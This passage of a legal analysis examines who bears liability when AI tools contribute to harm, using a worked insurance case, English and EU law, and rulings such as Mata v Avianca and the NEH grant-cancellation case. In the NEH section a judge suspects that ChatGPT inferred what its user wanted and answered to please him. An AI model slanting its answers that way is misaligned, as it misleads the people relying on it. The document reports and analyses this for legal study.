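In a negligence claim, a court decides duty, breach and causation before it decides how much of the loss each defendant should bear, whereas onlookers may blame whoever had the clearest duty to check. This section uses English law, even though the worked case is in euros, because a group of lawyers has recently applied these steps to AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the 2026 legal statement of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its overall theme, according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is that established principles can deal with AI. The statement doesn't bind judges, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have widely cited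 the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

### Duty and breach

An insurer is liable for the carelessness of a nurse it employs, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. It is not automatically liable for an AI tool's error, because the tool is not a legal person. The patient must show that somebody was careless in building, choosing, using or checking the tool, unless the insurer has a non-delegable duty, which means it stays liable even if it engages someone else to perform that duty.

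The developer may owe the patient a duty too. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports the taskforce's example of software that reads medical scans. Its developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The missing fall fits this description well. The case against the developer of the prediction tool is weaker, because the physician could see the 14-day figure and question it.

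Breach depends on what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, which courts decide using expert evidence and industry guidance. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that a professional who doesn't understand a tool, or doesn't oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence. A developer may have a defence if a reasonable programmer could hardly have predicted the failure. That defence would be weak if the developer of a summary tool had tested only for false statements and not for missing facts, since summarising always involves leaving things out.

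Perhaps nobody breached a duty. If the physician reasonably relied on the tool and the developer built it with reasonable care, the negligence claim fails, however badly the patient was hurt.

### Proving what would have happened

The court next applies the but-for test. When the breach is a failure to act, the court must ask what would have happened if the defendant had acted properly. CLIC's *Factual causation* gives the example of a man with arsenic poisoning whom a hospital doctor negligently sent home without a proper examination. The hospital was not liable, because treatment would have come too late to save him.

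The patient in the worked case faces two such questions in a row. In the invented panel, 20% of physicians recommended a longer stay without knowing about the fall, and 70% did so when they knew. The insurer's physician recommended a short stay without knowing, and so resembles the other 80%. If learning of a fall never makes a physician recommend a shorter stay, 50 of every 80 such physicians, or 62.5%, would have changed their recommendation. Suppose also that medical experts estimate a 75% chance that a longer stay would have prevented the injury.

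A court that takes the questions one at a time will find both answers more likely than not and award the whole 100,000 euros, but a court that multiplies the two probabilities to assess the whole chain will get 47% and award nothing. Neither would award 47,000 euros. English judges usually treat a fact as certain once it is more likely than not, which favours the patient here.

Missing evidence can help the patient if the defendant is to blame for it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a ship's steward claimed that noise at work had damaged his hearing, but his employer had never measured the noise. The Court of Appeal held that in such cases a judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere explains that this could apply to AI where a developer failed to record inputs, or where a professional failed to note why an output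 seemed reliable. This is milder than the presumption against trustees who mix money, because the patient still has to bring some evidence.

A few cases relax the test itself. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers negligently exposed them to it. Nobody could establish medically whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Lavy and colleagues suggest that the opacity of AI might lead a court to do the same. This seems doubtful for the insurer's tools, because an expert can put the fall back into the file and run the prediction again. No such test was possible in *Fairchild*. It is hard to establish what the physician would have done, but courts have long answered questions of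 that kind without relaxing the test.

### Material contribution

A separate line of cases began with *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). Wardlaw worked in a steel foundry for eight years and developed a lung disease from silica dust. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and the employer was not at fault for it because nobody knew how to prevent it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction equipment the employer had failed to maintain. Wardlaw could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. The House of Lords still held the employer liable because the grinder dust had made a material (more than trivial) contribution to the disease.

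According to *A detailed guide to material contribution causation* (Axon, 2022), the rule then spread from industrial disease to medical negligence because both often involve a mixture of wrongful and innocent causes. In medicine, these causes are typically periods of delay in treatment. A disease may go untreated for a week before any competent doctor would have diagnosed it, and for another week because a particular doctor was careless.

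Lavy and colleagues find "no reason in principle" why the rule could not apply to AI. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one with human staff and the other run by AI. Both negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold.

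As stated, the example doesn't quite illustrate the rule. If it took both discharges to cross the threshold, removing either would have prevented the harm, so each passes the ordinary but-for test. If one discharge was enough, each plant could have caused the harm by itself. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the rule as covering contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient, and an example of this needs at least three plants. Suppose three plants discharge 40 units each and the threshold is 70. One discharge would not cross it but any two would, so no single plant's discharge was necessary or sufficient for the harm. A strict but-for test would then excuse all three.

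The example of the five false statements has the same structure, because any three of them would have been enough to persuade the physician. If a different firm was at fault for each statement, the rule would prevent each firm from avoiding liability on the ground that the other four statements would have been enough. But if a single developer's tool wrote all five, the patient doesn't need the rule, because without that tool there would have been no false statements. The patient in the worked case doesn't need it either if the omission and both missed checks were each a but-for cause.

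How far the rule extends is unsettled. Mandagere confines it to cases with several wrongdoers, which is hard to reconcile with *Bonnington*, where the hammers' dust was nobody's fault. The difference could matter for AI, because some of the errors in a file may also be nobody's fault. Courts have also disagreed about whether the rule applies to injuries that don't get worse with a larger dose. In a case summarised by ICLR, which publishes law reports, a judge held a company liable for all the consequences of a worker's Parkinson's disease on the basis of material contribution. The Court of Appeal allowed the company's appeal in 2023. It accepted that the rule can apply to such diseases, but found too little evidence that the solvent at issue had contributed to the worker's disease.

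### How small a cause can be

Lord Reid, one of the judges in *Bonnington*, used the de minimis principle to exclude trivial causes. A contribution within the principle is not material, he wrote, but "any contribution which does not fall within that exception must be material". There is therefore no middle category between trivial and material contributions.

Judges have refused to set a minimum percentage that a contributor must reach to be liable. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), asbestos at a factory had raised a woman's risk of mesothelioma by only 18% over the risk from the general environment, and the UK Supreme Court held that this was enough for liability. In *Carder v University of Exeter* (2016), the last of several employers accounted for 2.3% of an electrician's exposure to asbestos. The Court of Appeal held it liable for that share of the damages because the exposure had made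 the electrician's condition slightly worse.

In *Lliuya v RWE* (2025), a German court considered a contribution of less than one percent. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, who lives below a glacial lake in the Peruvian Andes, asked the energy company RWE to pay about 0.38% of the cost of protecting his home from a flood, matching its estimated share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. A lower court had dismissed the claim in 2016, partly because so many emitters contribute to warming that it saw no clear causal link to any one of them. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm disagreed on that point. It considered RWE's share significant because few emitters have a larger one, and held that a major emitter can in principle be required to pay.

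Lliuya still lost, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%. The court's view of small shares therefore did not decide the case, and other courts are free to reject it. The claim was also unusual because it relied on a property owner's right to stop interference, which doesn't require fault, and asked RWE to pay only its own share. A court might be less willing to make someone with a 0.38% share pay for everything. Climate claimants elsewhere have asked for broader rules. Garden Court Chambers' *Material contribution* describes a New Zealand case, *Smith v Fonterra*, in which the claimant argues that contributors should be responsible even if the harm would have happened without them.

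Unlike the statutory thresholds for AI, these rules apply regardless of a tool's share of the work. Splitting the work among 15 small tools would therefore not protect the insurer in such a claim, though it might make the patient's investigation much more expensive.

### Later people in the chain

Even a but-for cause may not lead to liability. To decide legal causation, courts ask whether a later event was so independent that it "broke the chain" between the breach and the harm. The developer of the summary tool has an obvious argument that the chain was broken, since a nurse, a physician and a supervisor all handled the case after the omission.

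It would probably fail. English courts usually excuse the person who made the first mistake only if what followed was much worse than ordinary carelessness, such as grossly negligent medical treatment. The developer also sold the tool knowing that busy people would rely on it. Lavy and colleagues cite *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which a woman sued the maker of a breast implant that had ruptured. The company had not adequately warned surgeons, and argued that her surgeon might not have passed a warning on. Canada's Supreme Court held that she did not have to prove that the surgeon would have done so. By the same reasoning, a developer that gave no warning about omissions could not defend itself by arguing that the nurse would probably have ignored one.

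A developer might argue instead that the AI system itself broke the chain of causation by doing something nobody had programmed. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, warned the taskforce during its consultation that accepting this argument would leave injured people without redress. Lavy and colleagues compare AI to a child, whose limited autonomy usually doesn't break the chain even when the child acts deliberately. The comparison is sensible up to a point, because the developer created the unpredictability and profits from it. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* similarly reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. In the worked case people were involved at every step, so the insurer faces a greater risk of liability than the developers do.

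### Who pays when one contributor is insolvent

After deciding who is liable, a court has to decide how much they owe. It first limits the claim to the difference the breach made. In *Environment Agency v Ellis*, a worker hurt his back in an accident, but his spine was already degenerating and would have caused the same symptoms about ten years later, so the judge reduced his damages accordingly. If the insurer could show that the patient would have suffered the same injury within a year anyway, the court would reduce the 100,000 euros too.

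Courts can divide some injuries between their causes. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), a man had developed asbestosis, which gets worse with each exposure to asbestos, while working for several employers. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of 75% of his loss against one of them. An injury from a single accident can't be divided this way, so a court could not attribute one part of the patient's broken hip to the nurse and another to the developer.

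English law usually makes those responsible for an indivisible injury jointly and severally liable, so the injured person may claim the whole loss from any one of them. The defendant who pays can then claim contributions from the others. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a court sets these at what is "just and equitable", considering each party's degree of fault and how much its conduct contributed to the damage. No formula converts these two factors into a percentage, so a figure from one of the causal formulas could at most inform the judge.

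Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to the insurer (including its staff), 30% to the developer of the summary tool and 20% to the developer of the prediction tool, and the summary tool's developer is insolvent. Under several liability, where each party owes only its own share, the patient loses the 30,000 euros that the insolvent firm should have paid. Under joint and several liability, the patient loses nothing, and the two solvent firms have to divide the missing 30,000 euros between them.

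| Rule | Patient receives | Insurer bears | Second developer bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Several liability | 70,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Joint and several, missing part shared 50 to 20 | 100,000 | 71,429 | 28,571 |
| Joint and several, insurer bears the missing part | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Joint and several, second developer bears the missing part | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

If the firms share the missing part in proportion to their fault, the insurer bears 21,429 euros of it and the second developer 8,571. Without such a rule, the result depends on whom the patient sues. A firm with 20% of the fault could pay half the loss, which is the usual objection to joint liability. The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the missing part, and the patient had no fault and no say in which software the insurer bought.

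Some American states compromise by making only the main wrongdoers jointly liable. In Texas, a wrongdoer is generally jointly liable only if it bears more than 50% of the responsibility. At exactly 50%, the insurer would not be jointly liable, and the patient would receive 70,000 euros. At 51%, the insurer would have to cover the full loss, so one percentage point of fault would be worth about 30,000 euros to the patient.

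British law has tried both proportionate and joint liability for mesothelioma. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords held that employers liable under *Fairchild* should each pay only for their share of the risk. Many of the old asbestos firms had gone out of business, so widows could recover only a fraction of their losses. Within three months, Parliament had restored joint liability for the disease.

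Contracts can change the final division. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin consider contracts between firms in the AI supply chain the most important legal framework for most commercial disputes. If the second developer's licence caps what it owes the insurer at 5,000 euros, an insurer that has paid the patient in full could bear 95,000 euros of the loss. The cap wouldn't reduce the patient's own claim against the developer, because the patient never agreed to it.

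An injured person's own carelessness also reduces the award. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI planner's route despite knowing that it is dangerous. A patient who said nothing after noticing that the insurer had overlooked the fall might lose part of the claim, but few patients see the summary.

### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, a patient may be able to claim against the developers without proving that they were careless. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the EU has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024. The revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, though an update that substantially changes an older tool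 can bring it under the new ones.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that it also abolishes the 500-euro threshold for property damage, so small claims now count. It still does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that lose their users' money. The patient in the worked case would have had no claim under the directive if they had stayed in the clinic and paid the bill, even though the insurer's decision would have been just as wrong.

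The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that one caused the other. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets.
- If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
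- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court must presume the causal link.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough for the patient to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption. The presumptions will help most with questions about the software and least with questions about what the physician would have done. A patient must also know that an AI tool was involved before asking a court to order disclosure.

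Two or more firms that are liable under the directive for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A firm can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to a third party's mistake, so the nurse's failure to notice the omission would not help the developer. But joint liability protects the patient from the first developer's insolvency only if the second developer's tool was also defective, and a prediction of 14 days may have been sound for the file it received. The directive probably doesn't cover the insurer. Januschewsky concludes that a business that only uses AI internally doesn't become a manufacturer and remains liable under the ordinary rules.

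The developer of the summary tool could also argue that its software worked and only the information was wrong. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, and the EU's top court had already applied a similar idea in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021). In that case, a newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer's argument looks like the weaker reading of the directive, since the software's purpose is to produce reliable summaries, but courts will have to settle it.

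Member states must pass national laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the Bundestag's 8 October vote on the German government's bill, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirms that the bill passed. The act appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October. Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the act covers apps and lets consumers claim for lost data. Austria is late. Its draft reached parliament on 23 October and consultation ended on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky found no sign of a government bill.

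Januschewsky advises software firms to act as if the new rules already applied. That is prudent for a firm but doesn't help a patient much, because a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company. Until Austria passes its law, an Austrian court can only interpret the existing act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

The United Kingdom is no longer bound by EU directives and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, whose definition of "product" fits software poorly. The law firm Clyde & Co expects that scanning equipment with built-in AI might count as a product under the act, but a chatbot might not. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing the definition.

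### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

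Members of the European Parliament disagreed on 22 October 2026 over whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In an interview with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, another Socialist member, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left.

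Kokalari's argument is weak on this point because the AI Act mainly regulates what firms must do in advance and gives an injured person no right to compensation. But reviving the 2022 text unchanged would not help the patient in the worked case either. Its preamble excluded harm that results from a human assessment when the AI system "only provided information or advice", on the reasoning that such harm can be traced to a human act. The insurer's process fits that description at every step. The drafters seem to have assumed that a human decision-maker makes causation easier to prove, but in this case the hardest thing to prove is what the human would have done. A new proposal would have to drop that exclusion to help in offices where people sign what AI has prepared.

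### What economic models recommend

Economists ask which division of liability would lead everyone to take worthwhile precautions. The simplest models have one firm that can make its AI tool safer and one user who can verify the output. Suppose 1% of AI summaries contain an omission that will cause a loss of 100,000 euros. The developer can halve that rate for 60 euros per file. The insurer can have a nurse compare the summary with the original for 200 euros per file, which catches 80% of the omissions.

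| Precautions | Their cost, euros per file | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Better tool only | 60 | 500 | 560 |
| Checking only | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Both | 260 | 100 | 360 |

The total cost is lowest when the insurer checks and the developer improves the tool, but no fixed division of the loss gives both a financial reason to do so. The insurer must bear more than 50% of the loss to keep checking an improved tool, and the developer must bear more than 60% to improve a tool that the insurer checks. These shares add up to more than 100%. If the insurer always bears 60%, it will check, but the developer then bears 40%, so improving the tool saves it 40 euros per file and costs 60. If the insurer bears only 30%, the developer will improve the tool, but checking then saves the insurer 120 euros and costs 200.

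A fixed division could work in this example if precautions cost less. But the problem is general when each party can choose from a continuous range of effort. Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that a team cannot give all its members the right incentives if it only divides their joint result among them. Each member bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only part of the benefit.

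The problem goes away if liability depends on what people did. In *Liability for Robots* (2022), Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose that a negligent operator pays, and that the manufacturer pays for accidents that happen without negligence. In the example, an insurer that fails to check bears the whole loss, so it checks. The developer then bears all remaining losses, so a better tool saves it 100 euros per file and costs 60. In the worked case, the insurer would pay the entire 100,000 euros if its staff never opened the original file, and the developer would pay it if the staff checked the file with proper care.

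This result depends on strong assumptions. The court must be able to tell whether a check took place, and a recorded approval is poor evidence of that. Checking must also work. If rushed nurses catch only 10% of omissions, a check on the improved tool costs 200 euros and prevents only 50 euros of expected loss, so requiring it wastes money. Finally, the parties must be able to pay. A developer with assets of only 50,000 euros can't lose more than that, so a better tool saves the developer 50 euros per file instead of 100, which is too little to justify spending 60. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if the premium depended on how often the tool leaves things out.

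In some models, the two firms can also bargain. Suppose the insurer owes the patient the whole loss whatever happened. It will check, and it will pay up to 100 euros more per file for the better tool, which costs the developer only 60 more to provide. Both firms then take their precautions without a court dividing the blame, as long as the insurer can tell which tool is better before buying. Unlike a patient, an insurer could do this by testing summary tools on files with known falls.

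## Holding one party responsible for the whole

Many legal rules make one party responsible in advance, usually whoever signed or the organisation that used the AI system, so the injured person doesn't have to find out how much the AI contributed. For example, if an insurer must compensate a patient for the whole loss whatever happened, the patient doesn't have to wait for a court to divide the blame.

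### The professional who signs

Courts have applied this approach to lawyers who cite cases that an AI system invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a filing against an airline, and a colleague signed it without checking the cases, several of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. Under US federal rules, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, so the colleague was responsible even though someone else had used ChatGPT.

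An English solicitor had a similar excuse in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025). The solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The High Court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator.

These outcomes seem fair because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and can refuse to sign. But an AI system can also leave out a real case that hurts the client's argument. Looking up every citation would not reveal the omission, so the lawyer would have to repeat the research to find it.

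The insurer's supervisor has the same difficulty with the missing fall. A rule could reasonably hold the supervisor responsible for errors visible in the letter. If it also covered facts found only in the original file, the supervisor would need access to that file and time to read it. Without both, the rule would make the supervisor a moral crumple zone by law. The supervisor also probably couldn't pay 100,000 euros.

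### Duties that an organisation keeps

A non-delegable duty keeps an organisation responsible for a task it has contracted out. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl had suffered severe brain damage during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent, however carefully it had chosen the contractor. Such a duty typically arises when a vulnerable person is in an organisation's care and has no control over how the organisation provides that care.

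The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies the idea to hospitals that use AI. A hospital must ensure that its patients receive careful treatment, and it keeps that duty when an AI system does part of the work. But the *Woodland* test requires negligence by whoever did the work, and software can't be negligent. A court might instead ask whether the same output would have been negligent if a person had produced it.

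In the worked case, this duty fits the rehabilitation clinic better than the insurer, which pays for the patient's care but does not provide it. The patient may have a stronger claim against the insurer under the insurance contract, because a firm that promises to do something generally remains bound when it uses someone else or software to do it.

### AI output as the company's own statement

In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google liable for the AI-generated summaries that appear with its search results. The security expert Bruce Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the court rejected the arguments that users can check the facts themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

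Schneier defends the result by comparing phone companies and newspapers. A phone company isn't responsible for what its customers say because it carries their words without choosing them, while a newspaper is responsible for what it chooses to print. An ordinary list of search results is closer to the phone company, but an AI summary is closer to the newspaper because it rewrites other people's material.

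In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to give. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Schneier's main objection to such defences is that if companies had to pay for their employees' mistakes but not for those of AI systems, they would have a reason to replace employees with AI even when it did worse work.

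The potential liability is large. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of Google's summaries and calculates that this amounts to 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That figure assumes every search produces a summary, so it is an upper limit, and most of the mistakes are harmless.

Treating AI output as the company's own statement helps people who were harmed by what they or others read, but it helps the insurer's patient less. The insurer never sent out the faulty summary. The letter it did send is clearly its own statement, but may contain nothing false, since it only announces that payments will stop on day 14.

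California has taken a more limited step. Since January 2026, it has barred any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault. The statute therefore stops defendants from shifting blame to the AI system, which can't pay damages, without making any one party responsible for everything. Under such a law, the insurer could not defend itself by saying that the summary tool left out the fall on its own, but it could still argue that the tool's developer was careless.

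### The US government and ChatGPT

A federal court in Manhattan examined an attempt to blame AI in much more detail. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and education, had awarded them to scholars, writers and institutions. The ruling describes a process in which AI and people contributed at several stages, much as they do at the insurer:

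1. NEH staff rated grants awarded since President Biden took office by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding.
2. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the administration's cost-cutting office, DOGE, looked for more grants to cancel. Both were in their twenties and had no experience with grants. Fox searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay".
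3. Fox also gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that NEH staff had considered unrelated to DEI. The prompt was "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and the answer had to start with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it.
4. Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets alongside the staff ratings. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.
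5. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists but did not know that ChatGPT had helped to produce them. McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, while conceding that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused.
6. Fox sent out the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

Some of ChatGPT's answers were absurd. It linked DEI to a museum pavilion for a whale skeleton, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and an edition of ancient Roman laws. It also linked DEI to a project about Chinese American veterans, but not to one for veterans in West Texas. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and answered accordingly. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and the words "relate at all" could have produced many of the same answers without that inference.

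The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination against particular viewpoints. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government could not identify one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale. The classifications therefore counted as the government's own. McMahon compared the government to a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations.

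The argument would probably have failed even if the court had treated ChatGPT as a separate actor, because Fox testified that some of the labels were right, including one for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis had forced into slave labour.

McMahon held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. McDonald's signature did not help the government on the question of authority, because McMahon called it a "fig leaf" for a decision that DOGE had made. On this question, as in an origin test, McMahon looked for the people who had really decided. That approach is compatible with punishing lawyers for what they sign, because a signature can give the signer duties without proving that the signer made the decision.

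The court did not have to measure ChatGPT's influence, which may have been smaller than the examples suggest. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 had a DEI label and roughly 420 did not. If none of the spared grants had a label either, DOGE cancelled about 91% of the unlabelled grants. McMahon found that the label was the only reason for cancelling the 1,057. But DOGE also wanted to clear out grants from the Biden years, so it might have cancelled many of the 1,057 whatever ChatGPT had answered. The government could have used this argument under a but-for test, but not under the court's approach.

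It also helped that the court could undo the decision. McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw them, but did not order it to pay any money, so there was no need to calculate each party's share of responsibility. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, was not a defendant, and the ruling does not settle whether an organisation in the government's position could recover anything from such a firm. In the insurer's case, reversing the decision after the patient's injury would come too late.

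Sidley's *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense* argues that the ruling has lessons for any company that builds AI into its work. The law firm summarizes the principle as follows: a decision-maker can't choose a tool for a task and then blame the tool for the result. McMahon's reasons for attributing the answers to the government apply just as well to a company that chooses its own software and acts on the output, although a district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts and a private insurer doesn't have to respect its customers' free-speech rights as the government does.

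Sidley also warns that superficial human review may give a company little protection, and treats the lack of any recorded disagreement with ChatGPT as a red flag. Here that lack is strong evidence of superficial review, because anyone who read the answers with care would have objected to the whale skeleton. It would mean little if the tool were nearly always right. A careful review could have led the government to a better decision, but on McMahon's reasoning the output would still have been the government's.

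### Mayrhofer's enterprise liability

Enterprise liability makes a business legally responsible for decisions its organisation produces. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, studies how this works when employees and AI systems decide together, mainly under German law. The business is usually easier for the injured person to identify than the employee who used the AI system, and it usually has more money.

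Mayrhofer examines a version in which the business pays only if it was itself at fault, though the name may suggest that it always pays. Under German law, which is less strict on employers than French law, an employer is liable for harm caused by its staff if it failed in its own duties. The law presumes such a failure until the employer disproves it.

A German business must choose, instruct and supervise its employees carefully, and in principle the same applies to its technical equipment, including AI. Mayrhofer adds that the business must also coordinate how employees and equipment work together. This duty could particularly help the insurer's patient, because the summary tool may be accurate enough for a draft and the nurse may be competent. The fault could instead be that the insurer never told the nurse to compare the summary with the original file, or gave the nurse no time to do so.

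AI systems also tend to fail in different situations from people. They are generally better with large amounts of data and common patterns, but worse with unusual cases. In Mayrhofer's example, a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar road sign in a new country might cause an accident, while a human driver could stop and ask a pedestrian what the sign means. A prediction based on typical patients may likewise be wrong for someone who has recently fallen. Recognising such exceptions is one of the main reasons to involve a physician, so a business that withholds the necessary facts from the physician loses much of the benefit.

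Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires only that the business take possible and reasonable measures, not that it prevent every harm. Mayrhofer proposes identifying which measures work through research on why people trust AI too much or too little, and using economics to decide which are worth their cost. In the earlier economic example, the nurse's comparison was clearly worth its 200 euros per file, so requiring it seems reasonable. If the supervisor then repeated the comparison with the same 80% success rate, it would cost another 200 euros but prevent only 160 euros of expected loss, so a court might not require it.

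An insurer that had taken every reasonable measure would owe the patient nothing. Mayrhofer's approach therefore makes clear whom to sue but does not guarantee compensation. It has the advantage of directing the court's attention to how the insurer organised the work, which the insurer can change.

### When human and AI inputs cannot be separated

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, give a different reason for not measuring shares. Human and AI inputs, they argue, are often impossible to separate. Their main example is a research agent, an AI system that searches for sources and writes a report. The user decides what the report is for, while the agent chooses the sources, weighs conflicting information and structures the text. It may also change the focus, for instance from the cost of limiting climate change to the ethics of adapting to it. The agent's behaviour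 is partly random and changes in response to the user, so nobody can reliably say which parts of the report came from the user and which from the agent.

They distinguish this from an image generator, where the roles remain clear. The user writes prompts and selects a picture, and the system only makes pictures.

Mukherjee and Chang conclude that rules based on whether a contribution came from a person or an AI fail when the two can't be separated, and that a court test for whether they can be separated would be too difficult to apply to ordinary work. They therefore propose "functional equivalence", under which the law treats human and AI contributions alike when it assigns rights and responsibility. They intend this as a practical default, not a claim that AI is morally equal to people, and point to laws that give electronic signatures the same legal force as ink on paper. For injuries,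 they would replace disputes about causation with enterprise-level liability and with strict or no-fault schemes for particular sectors, in which the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

The claim that inputs can't be separated is less convincing for the insurer's process than for a research agent. The insurer's tools and employees work in steps, each passing a document to the next. If the insurer saved the AI summary before the nurse opened it, the saved copy would show that the fall was already missing. The claim is stronger for the assessment. A saved copy of the prediction would show that the AI tool proposed 14 days, but not whether the physician would have reached the same figure without it.

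It may be possible to estimate an error's effect without knowing its origin. If nobody can tell whether the AI tool or the nurse removed the fall from the summary, a panel of physicians could still estimate how much the omission mattered. Mukherjee and Chang's argument about origins therefore doesn't show that courts should give up on causation.

They also limit their rule to cases where the origin remains unclear "after reasonable provenance practices", meaning reasonable efforts to record where material came from. This limit is sensible, but a court would have to decide whether the inputs can be separated before it could apply the rule, which is the kind of test they consider unworkable. They could answer that judging whether a firm kept reasonable records, which courts have experience doing, is much easier than taking a text apart sentence by sentence. But the rule would apply to fewer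 decisions as record-keeping improved, and perhaps to very few in offices whose software saved every draft automatically.

An insurer with unreasonably poor records would not meet the condition, which is good because a neutral default could reward it for losing the evidence. A presumption against whoever caused the gap, like the one used against trustees who mix trust money with their own, would be a better rule for such an insurer.

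A stronger argument for treating human and AI contributions alike applies even when records are perfect. English law holds the insurer liable when a nurse negligently leaves the fall out of a summary, but not automatically when an AI tool makes the same omission. The patient suffers the same injury in both cases and had no say in whether the insurer used a nurse or an AI tool. A court could remove this difference by holding the AI summary to the standard of a competent nurse.

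### Costs and incentives

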